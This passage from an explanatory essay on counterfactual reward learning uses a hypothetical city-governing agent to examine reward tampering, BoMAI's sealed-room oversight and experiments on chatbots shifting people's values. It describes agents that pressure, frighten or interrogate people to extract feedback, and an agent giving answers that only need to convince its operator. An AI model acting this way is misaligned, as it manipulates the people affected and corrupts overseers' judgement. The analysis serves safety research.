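The mentor has less and less to do, because the agent has only a limited amount to learn. In episode $i$ the agent expects to gain at least $p_i\,\text{IG}_i$ bits, and $p_i$ is at most $\eta\,\text{IG}_i$, so $p_i^2 \leq \eta\, p_i\,\text{IG}_i$. The proof in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the fact that the total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs, $\text{Ent}(w)$. If those beliefs give the true combination of world and mentor a probability of $w^*$, then

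$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2 \;\leq\; \frac{\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w^*}.$$

This bound is finite but can be very loose. It is two million when $\eta = 0.1$, the entropy is 20 bits and $w^*$ is one in a million. The bound also allows the mentor to take over infinitely many times, though less and less often. For example, if $p_i$ were $1/i$, the mentor would run about 14 of the first million episodes.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results require the agent's hypotheses to include the true world and the mentor's true policy, so the agent needs far too much computation to run. A related agent, Mentee, plans beyond a single episode and has similar guarantees. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an approximate version of it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a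 reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

The guarantees make only the exploration safe. Mentee can still fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues agree that a mentor who simply vetoes dangerous actions would be better if the mentor can recognise danger. But in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a disastrous course of action only because it is too unfamiliar to think of, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it.

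A default policy could work the same way. In the imagined city, a human official would take over whenever there was a lot to learn and would decide what to ask and how. The agent then could not choose its wording for the sake of the information it extracts. The official might well ask about trams, which the previous administration's routine would never have done, but the feedback would still cover only what officials think to ask. The designers would also have to fix the beliefs that determine the information gain, as they would for any knowledge-seeking default policy.

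As a further safeguard against harm, BoMAI runs in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode and sets its remaining rewards to zero, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase its reward for that episode. This setup does not protect the operator's judgement. The agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues think that people can deal with this by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. In reward learning, however, the operator's judgement is the evidence about the goal.

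### Feedback from people under pressure

Everitt and Hutter prove that a counterfactual agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its feedback, but feedback under the default policy can still be corrupt. Suppose that 40% of residents want a tram, but the default policy would send everyone a letter warning that house prices will collapse without one, and 75% would then say they want it. (This example and the next are illustrations, not results from the papers.) The real AIgov asks a neutral question, and 40% say "yes". It also knows how people react to such warnings, so it correctly infers that 75% would have said "yes" after getting the letter. If the reward predictor rewards whatever most people say they want, AIgov builds the tram line even though it knows that most residents don't want it.

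The theorem holds here, as it does for any fixed default policy. Flooding the web form would not change the 75% figure, so AIgov gains nothing from it.

A default policy like this can also lead the agent to manipulate real people. A counterfactual agent still has an incentive to gather evidence about the imagined feedback, which here depends on how people would respond to a frightening letter. If AIgov were unsure how they would respond, sending the letter to a few hundred real residents would be a very effective way to find out.

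This is why Everitt and Hutter want an unoptimised default policy. A knowledge-seeking policy is optimised, but for gaining information, so it doesn't favour any particular answer. Whether that is enough depends on how it gets people to answer. Everitt and Hutter worry that an information-seeking agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

Suppose half the residents want a tram and half do not, and a default policy can ask them in four ways. Supporters who answer always say "yes", but pressure makes some opponents say "yes" too. The table shows how much information each way of asking gains per resident about what they wanted before being asked. One column assumes the policy knows exactly how pressure affects answers. The other measures information by the beliefs of a reward predictor that treats every answer as sincere.

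| How the policy asks | Residents who answer | Opponents who say "yes" | "Yes" among the answers | Bits, knowing the effect of pressure | Bits, at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, politely | 40% | 0% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Repeatedly, until they answer | 100% | 30% | 65% | 0.49 | 1 |
| With a frightening letter | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.31 | 1 |
| With a threat to anyone who says "no" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

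A policy that accounts for how pressure affects answers gains nothing from threats, because everyone who is threatened gives the same answer, which is therefore uninformative. It still pesters people, because the information gained from extra answers outweighs the information lost to false ones. A policy that instead maximises the face-value measure is indifferent between pestering, frightening and threatening people, and favours all three over asking politely.

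Pestering would do little damage if the reward predictor could correct for it. A predictor designed to account for 30% of opponents giving in could work back from 65% to the true figure of 50%. But specifying the 30% is the same likelihood problem that direct learners face.

In the real city, the agent's reward function may restrain it. If people would have said under the default policy that they hate interrogation, a counterfactual agent loses reward by interrogating them. It will still interrogate them if the answer is valuable enough. In the version of the career gridworld where both careers are worth 10, the mother's answer raises the child's average score by 4.6, so the child will force her to answer unless it expects doing so to lower its score by more than that. A pure knowledge seeker has no such penalty to weigh. When it is used as the default policy, however, it interrogates only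 imaginary people, which harms nobody and even helps if they tell the truth under pressure.

### How far conversation moves people's answers

Experiments with chatbots give some idea of how large the distortion could be. For *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) recruited 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers their current city. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Rahman and colleagues used it to compare how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

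Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without recommending a decision or advocating any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Everyone handled the first and third dilemmas without AI.

Compared with the readers, the people who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On average, all the groups initially gave more weight to social values, but after the conversation the three chatbot groups gave more weight to personal ones. By the third dilemma, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

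A reward predictor trained on answers from just after the conversation would therefore rank the two kinds of value in the wrong order, even though nobody had tried to persuade anyone. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect. The participants were also advising strangers, not saying what they wanted for themselves.

When a chatbot does try to persuade, the effect can last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks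 later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. Ratings hardly changed after chats about unrelated matters. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

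Participants could not reliably tell that the AI had influenced them. Teng and colleagues found that people rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions of the AI did not predict how much their values changed. Designers therefore cannot detect distorted feedback just by asking people whether they trust the system or find it persuasive.

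An agent's questions can also affect the feedback people later give on its actions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. When the assistant first asked clarifying questions, people felt better understood, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in the parts of the decision the questions had covered. If AIgov asks residents carefully about trams, they may be less likely to object when it gets the tram line wrong.

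There is some evidence that asking people questions influences them less than giving them answers. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) reports that, in tasks where people evaluated information, participants changed 62.8% of their initial answers after an AI asked them probing questions and 79.8% after it gave them a direct answer. Both rates are high, but the tasks had correct answers, so many of the changes may have been improvements.

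A change of mind after a conversation isn't always a distortion, since people may have thought harder. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes telling the two apart by comparing how people's views on policy proposals change after talking to an AI with how views changed in deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals. If the two changes match, a designer could argue that the conversation helped people reflect. That argument requires accepting deliberative polls as the standard, which is itself a choice of target.

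### Results that would favour each proposal

None of these experiments trained a system to extract as much information as it could, which is what a knowledge-seeking default policy would do. In a direct test, researchers would record what people want and then randomly assign them to such a system, a fixed list of neutral questions, or no questions. The researchers would ask everyone what they want again immediately afterward and some weeks later.

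The case for a knowledge-seeking default policy would be much stronger if the trained system shifted people's answers no more than the neutral list did, and if the shifts soon faded. Rahman and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging about whether the shifts fade. They suggest that a default policy should wait a while between discussing a subject with people and asking what they want, and in a simulation waiting only takes more computation. Teng and colleagues' results suggest that waiting would not help if the system had learned to persuade.

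An inactive or cautious default policy would look better if even the neutral list caused large and lasting changes. Designers would then have to accept poor coverage to get undistorted answers.

A random default policy relies on accidental influences cancelling out, which they would do if different ways of asking pushed people in different directions. But the three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment all moved people in nearly the same direction, so choosing among them at random would not have removed the shift.

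Learning from the feedback actually received would gain most from a reliable way to predict each person's shift, because a direct learner could then correct for it. Such prediction is difficult partly because the same message can push people in opposite directions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but framed them differently. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing, but a third of conservatives hardened their original position after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did more than half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured increases. A single correction for everyone would make the estimates for these people worse, so the learner would need to know how each person reacts to being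 asked.

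## Whether an agent can predict the feedback another policy would have produced

A counterfactual agent has to predict the feedback that defines its target, so a wrong model of people gives it the wrong goal. The theorem about tampering doesn't rule this out, because its proof uses only the agent's beliefs and holds even when they are false. For example, if AIgov wrongly believes that residents would have praised empty buses, it will run empty buses without tampering with anything.

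### Causes that work alike in both worlds

Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent can learn the mechanism behind the reward function, and that this mechanism is stable and works the same way in both worlds. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the mechanism is the user's habit of correcting the reward function whenever the agent comes by. Once the agent has learned this, it can predict the result of a visit it never made.

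The condition is harder to meet in a city. Residents' attitudes to trams may drift over ten years, and some events are too rare for AIgov to learn how people respond to them. Residents who have watched AIgov make mistakes for months may also answer its questions warily, whereas they would have answered frankly under the default policy. AIgov can allow for this if its model includes trust. The rule that trusting people answer frankly and wary people do not may hold under both policies, even though the amount of trust differs. The assumption therefore allows people to behave differently under the two policies, but requires the agent's model to include whatever causes the difference.

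Everitt and Hutter's algorithm takes as input a model that predicts the feedback another policy would have produced. In their example, the agent has already explored the grid and learned how the user updates the reward function. So even a default policy that is only simulated depends on real-world exploration.

### Real data for an imagined policy

The amount of real exploration depends on the default policy. If the policy runs the city as the previous administration did, AIgov can learn from years of records. But if the policy consults residents about trams, which nobody has done before, the records won't contain their answers. AIgov could extrapolate from consultations about buses, but the obvious way to find out is to actually ask residents about trams. The unusual questions that would improve a default policy's coverage are therefore the hardest to simulate. A knowledge-seeking default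 policy that starts from the agent's own initial beliefs is an extreme case, because it favours actions whose results the agent could not yet predict.

As with importance sampling, this gets harder as episodes get longer, because fewer real episodes will match the default policy at every step. If people's responses depend only on the present situation, the agent can learn about each step separately. But if responses depend on everything that came before, as a person's patience with questions does, the agent needs either the rare episodes that match completely or a good model of how earlier steps affect responses.

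### What people would say, and what this person would have said

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a driver's questions to illustrate two kinds of prediction. "If I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is an interventional question, about what an action would do. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is a counterfactual question, about a past event, and its answer must take into account what actually happened.

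Suppose AIgov's default policy would ask each resident by letter whether they want a tram, but AIgov actually sends a visitor to the door. In trials on random samples, 50% of residents said "yes" to a letter and 70% to a visitor. (The numerical examples about AIgov in this section are illustrations.) One resident has just said "yes" to a visitor. Would this resident have said "yes" to a letter?

The general prediction is 50%, but it does not use the resident's actual answer. How much that answer should change the prediction depends on how the two responses are related in the same person. The table shows three possibilities, all of which fit the trials.

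| How the two answers are related | "Yes" to both | "Yes" only to a letter | "Yes" only to a visitor | "No" to both | Chance that this resident would have said "yes" to a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors never turn a "yes" into a "no" | 50% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 71% |
| The answers are unrelated | 35% | 15% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| The answers conflict as often as possible | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 29% |

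Larger trials would not help, because nobody can ask the same resident both ways at the same moment without one question affecting the other.

The uncertainty disappears if AIgov needs only the total for the city, because half the residents would have said "yes" to a letter in all three rows. The uncertainty remains for a household robot with one owner, or for a city government that wants to know which streets would have asked for a tram stop.

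Everitt and Hutter's algorithm falls between the two kinds of prediction, because it carries over only the user's inferred intention from the real events to the simulated ones. Anything else the real events revealed about the user, such as a bad mood, has no effect on the simulation unless the designers add it to the model.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can identify

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) shows which counterfactual probabilities can be calculated from experiments. It assumes that we have the results of every possible experiment and a diagram showing which variables affect each other directly and which share hidden causes. A probability is identifiable if every causal model that fits the diagram and the results gives the same value for it. The three rows of the table give different values, so the probability for the visited resident is not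 identifiable.

The same problem arises whenever one variable $X$ directly affects another variable $Y$. Let $Y_x$ be the value $Y$ would take if someone set $X$ to $x$. Experiments can reveal the probabilities of $Y_x$ and $Y_{x'}$ separately, but they do not determine the joint probability

$$P(Y_x = y,\; Y_{x'} = y').$$

Here $X$ is the way of asking and $Y$ is the answer. Shpitser and Pearl also give a general test. Roughly, identification fails if the question gives a variable conflicting values in different worlds and that variable directly affects others that are linked by hidden causes. A counterfactual reward learner's question often has this form, because the default policy would have acted differently from the agent, the action directly affects what the user says, and the user's hidden state of mind influences the answer in both worlds.

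Some similar questions do have an answer. Suppose that letters and visits are the only options, and that the council used to choose whom to visit. It visited 40% of residents and wrote to the other 60%, of whom 60% said "yes". In a trial that sent letters to a random sample of everyone, 50% said "yes". If $p$ is the share of the visited group who would have said "yes" to a letter, then

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4\,p = 0.5,$$

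so $p = 0.35$. This method works for any choice between two options. With a third, such as a phone call, the equation would have two unknowns, and whether there was a solution would depend on the causal diagram. The calculation also uses only how the council approached people. It doesn't use what the visited residents said, which is the evidence a counterfactual agent wants to use.

Extra assumptions can determine the answer. If visitors never turn a "yes" into a "no", the probability for the visited resident is 71%. In a linear model, every counterfactual is identifiable. For instance, if a visit adds two points to everyone's rating of the tram, a resident who gives it 7 out of 10 after a visit would have given it 5 in reply to a letter. But Wise and colleagues found that the same message can push people in opposite directions, which would violate both assumptions. Without such assumptions,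 AIgov can conclude only that the probability is between 29% and 71%.

A Bayesian agent would still arrive at a single number, but its prior would determine where in that range the number fell, and more trials would not correct it. This weakens the scheme's advantage over direct learning, that designers need not specify how feedback arises. The agent can learn how often people give each answer, but the designers still have to make assumptions about how one person's answers in two worlds are related.

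In practice, designers will not have the results of every experiment. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) gives a complete method for deciding what can be identified from whatever observations and experiments are available. Designers could use it to check whether the trials they are willing to run would be enough to simulate a proposed default policy.

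The simplest solution is for the real agent to do what the default policy would have done. Shpitser and Pearl treat a variable as the same in two worlds if it has the same causes with the same values in both. If AIgov sends the default policy's letter in the same circumstances, the real reply is the counterfactual reply. This favours a cautious default policy that makes one short visit or asks one standard question, since the real agent can easily do the same before doing other work.

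### When the imagined world moves too far away

The two worlds can drift apart over many steps. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, show that real observations can then stop affecting the prediction altogether. They use a model called Gumbel-max, which Oberst and Sontag introduced in 2019 and which supplies an assumption about how outcomes in two worlds are related. At each step, every possible next state receives a score, and the state with the highest score is the one that occurs:

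$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s} \big\{ \log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + G_{s,t} \big\}.$$

Here $P(s \mid S_t, A_t)$ is the probability of reaching state $s$ from the current state and action, and $G_{s,t}$ is a random number, drawn separately for each state at each step, that represents luck. The real outcome is evidence about these numbers, and the model reuses them in the imagined world.

Suppose a notice from AIgov gets an angry reply one time in ten and a friendly reply otherwise, and a resident replies angrily. The default policy would have sent a different notice, which in general is equally likely to get an angry reply or no reply. By this formula, the real reply raises the probability that the resident would have replied angrily to the default notice from 50% to 91%. Now suppose the default policy would instead have invited the resident to a meeting, which the resident had a 50% chance of attending.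 Attending and staying away were not possible outcomes of the real notice, so the formula treats the real reply as no evidence about either. The probability of attending stays at 50%, even though a resident who replied angrily might well be more likely to attend.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that whenever the real step and the imagined step have no possible next state in common, the agent predicts only what generally happens. It still appears to infer what would have happened in this case.

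They address this by limiting the imagined path, which may enter states where the observation has no influence only if it could reach a state with influence again within $k$ steps. They tested in three models how much this limit restricts a search for better decisions.

In a four-by-four grid, the real path ended in a dangerous square. With $k$ up to 6, the search found nothing better because every permitted path led back to that square. It could reach the goal with $k$ of 7 or more. The second model was an epidemic with nine susceptible people, one infected person and 20 vaccines, in which the real policy did nothing for seven steps. Vaccinating the infected person at the start would have ended the epidemic, but the search could choose this only when the limit was removed. With $k = 3$, only 43 of the 19,355 states remained available.

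The third model simulated a patient with sepsis over ten steps. When the patient survived but did not recover enough to leave hospital, the search found the best treatment with $k = 3$. When the real treatment ended in catastrophe, finding a better one required a much looser limit, because the first few treatments mattered most and changing them led far from the real path.

These experiments used known probabilities, so they show how much is lost because of the limit, not how accurate the predictions are. The loss of influence would also be less complete for a reward learner. In these models, luck at one step is independent of luck at the next, but a user's wish for diamonds lasts and is the same in both worlds. A real correction is therefore evidence of that wish however far the worlds have diverged. It is much weaker evidence about passing circumstances, such as what the user had just been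 reading.

The result therefore favours default policies that stay close to the agent's real behaviour or ask about lasting wishes. A long random walk strays far from the agent's real behaviour. So does inaction if the real agent acts often, because after a year the imagined city would have little in common with the one AIgov had been running.

### Predicting what users would have come to like

Recommender systems change what their users like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict these changes before deployment. Their baseline is a recommender that picks items at random, to approximate having no recommender. One of their scores for a new system measures how well its users' choices fit the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. This score is very close to a counterfactual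 reward with a random default policy.

The researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose to estimate each user's next preferences. The records don't include preferences, so the researchers assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices and train the network to match the real choices. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they simulate its recommendations and the user's choices one step at a time.

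In the counterfactual version, a second network infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The simulation then starts from those preferences and uses the other recommender. As in Everitt and Hutter's algorithm, only part of the user's state of mind carries over into the simulation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimates less accurate.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They collected 10,000 histories of ten steps each under a mixture of recommenders. The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. It also reproduced the average drift under the random recommender, although it had not trained on data from that recommender. The table compares true and estimated scores for fit with the preferences users would have had under the random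 recommender.

| How the new recommender trained | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| On the users, for engagement only | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| On the users, with penalties for shifting preferences | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| On the network's simulated users, for engagement only | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| On the network's simulated users, with penalties | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The estimates correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above the other two. But for the recommenders that shifted people's preferences most, the estimates were more than three points too high, and were positive when the true scores were negative. A counterfactual agent that relied on such estimates would underestimate the harm in its most manipulative plans.

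This is encouraging for a random default policy where random actions are harmless and past data come from varied policies, as they may on a large website. A city, however, has no data on what happens when its government acts at random. Carroll and colleagues warn that the estimates can be less accurate if a new policy takes users far from anything in the data, and that real users may require much more, and more varied, data than simulated ones.

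### How well language models predict individuals

A language model can answer almost any question in the role of a particular person, so it is an obvious tool for simulating feedback. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,784 Americans in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. Predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 0.833.

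| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model, with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model and more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The personal answers hardly improved accuracy. They helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The main model was GPT-4.1, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

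*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites two earlier projects that reported much better results, with models reaching 86% and about 88% of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions twice. Peng and colleagues object that those projects used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. In their own studies, the models reproduced people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. This suggests that predictions will be less reliable for default policies that ask unfamiliar questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that low average error does not show that a model can predict individuals, because models often give answers close to what people in general would say.

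Predictions for a whole population were not very accurate either. The models' average answers differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people. The models' answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people's were, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If AIgov simulated residents this way, it might overestimate how much they would like being governed by an AI.

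A constant bias would matter less if the agent only had to compare two policies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a condition, due to Perkowski, under which a model's errors cancel in such comparisons. Suppose a model overestimates support for the tram by ten points after both letters and visits. It still predicts the difference between them correctly, so AIgov could measure support after real visits and subtract that difference. This fails if the bias is ten points for letters and twenty for visits. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that a model's answers can look realistic even when it is wrong about what an intervention would change.

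A model can also simulate the same resident's answers to a letter and to a visit, whereas an experiment can observe only one of the two. But simulating both answers doesn't solve the identification problem. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes a way to tell which conclusions from such pairs data can support and which still depend on assumptions. Trials could check how often simulated residents say "yes" to each approach, but not whether the model has paired the answers correctly.

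An AI's influence on people is also hard to predict. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested how well language models could predict how much conversations with an AI would change people's beliefs. The highest correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.54, for conversations in which the AI used personal information to push people in a harmful direction. When the AI used personal information with good intentions, the four models' correlations were 0.18 to 0.34. Adding demographics and personality scores did not consistently help. A default policy that influences people gently and with good intentions may therefore be harder to simulate than a crude one, and a policy that barely influences them avoids this problem.

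More capable models may do better, but capability alone may not be enough. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites evidence that the later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into an assistant, make it behave less like a person. Training on a particular kind of human behaviour can help in some settings, and AIgov would have years of residents' answers to train on.

For many questions, though, it would be easier to actually carry out the default policy, as in the scheme with randomly chosen months, but on a random sample of people. If 400 residents answer a yes-or-no question, the result will usually be within five percentage points of the result for the whole city, although it will not show how any other individual would have answered. AIgov's earlier influence on residents would remain a problem, as it was in that scheme. The method suits a cautious policy that sends a short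 questionnaire, and a knowledge-seeking policy if its questions are harmless. A city government cannot apply inaction or random control to only 400 residents, so the method does not work for those policies.
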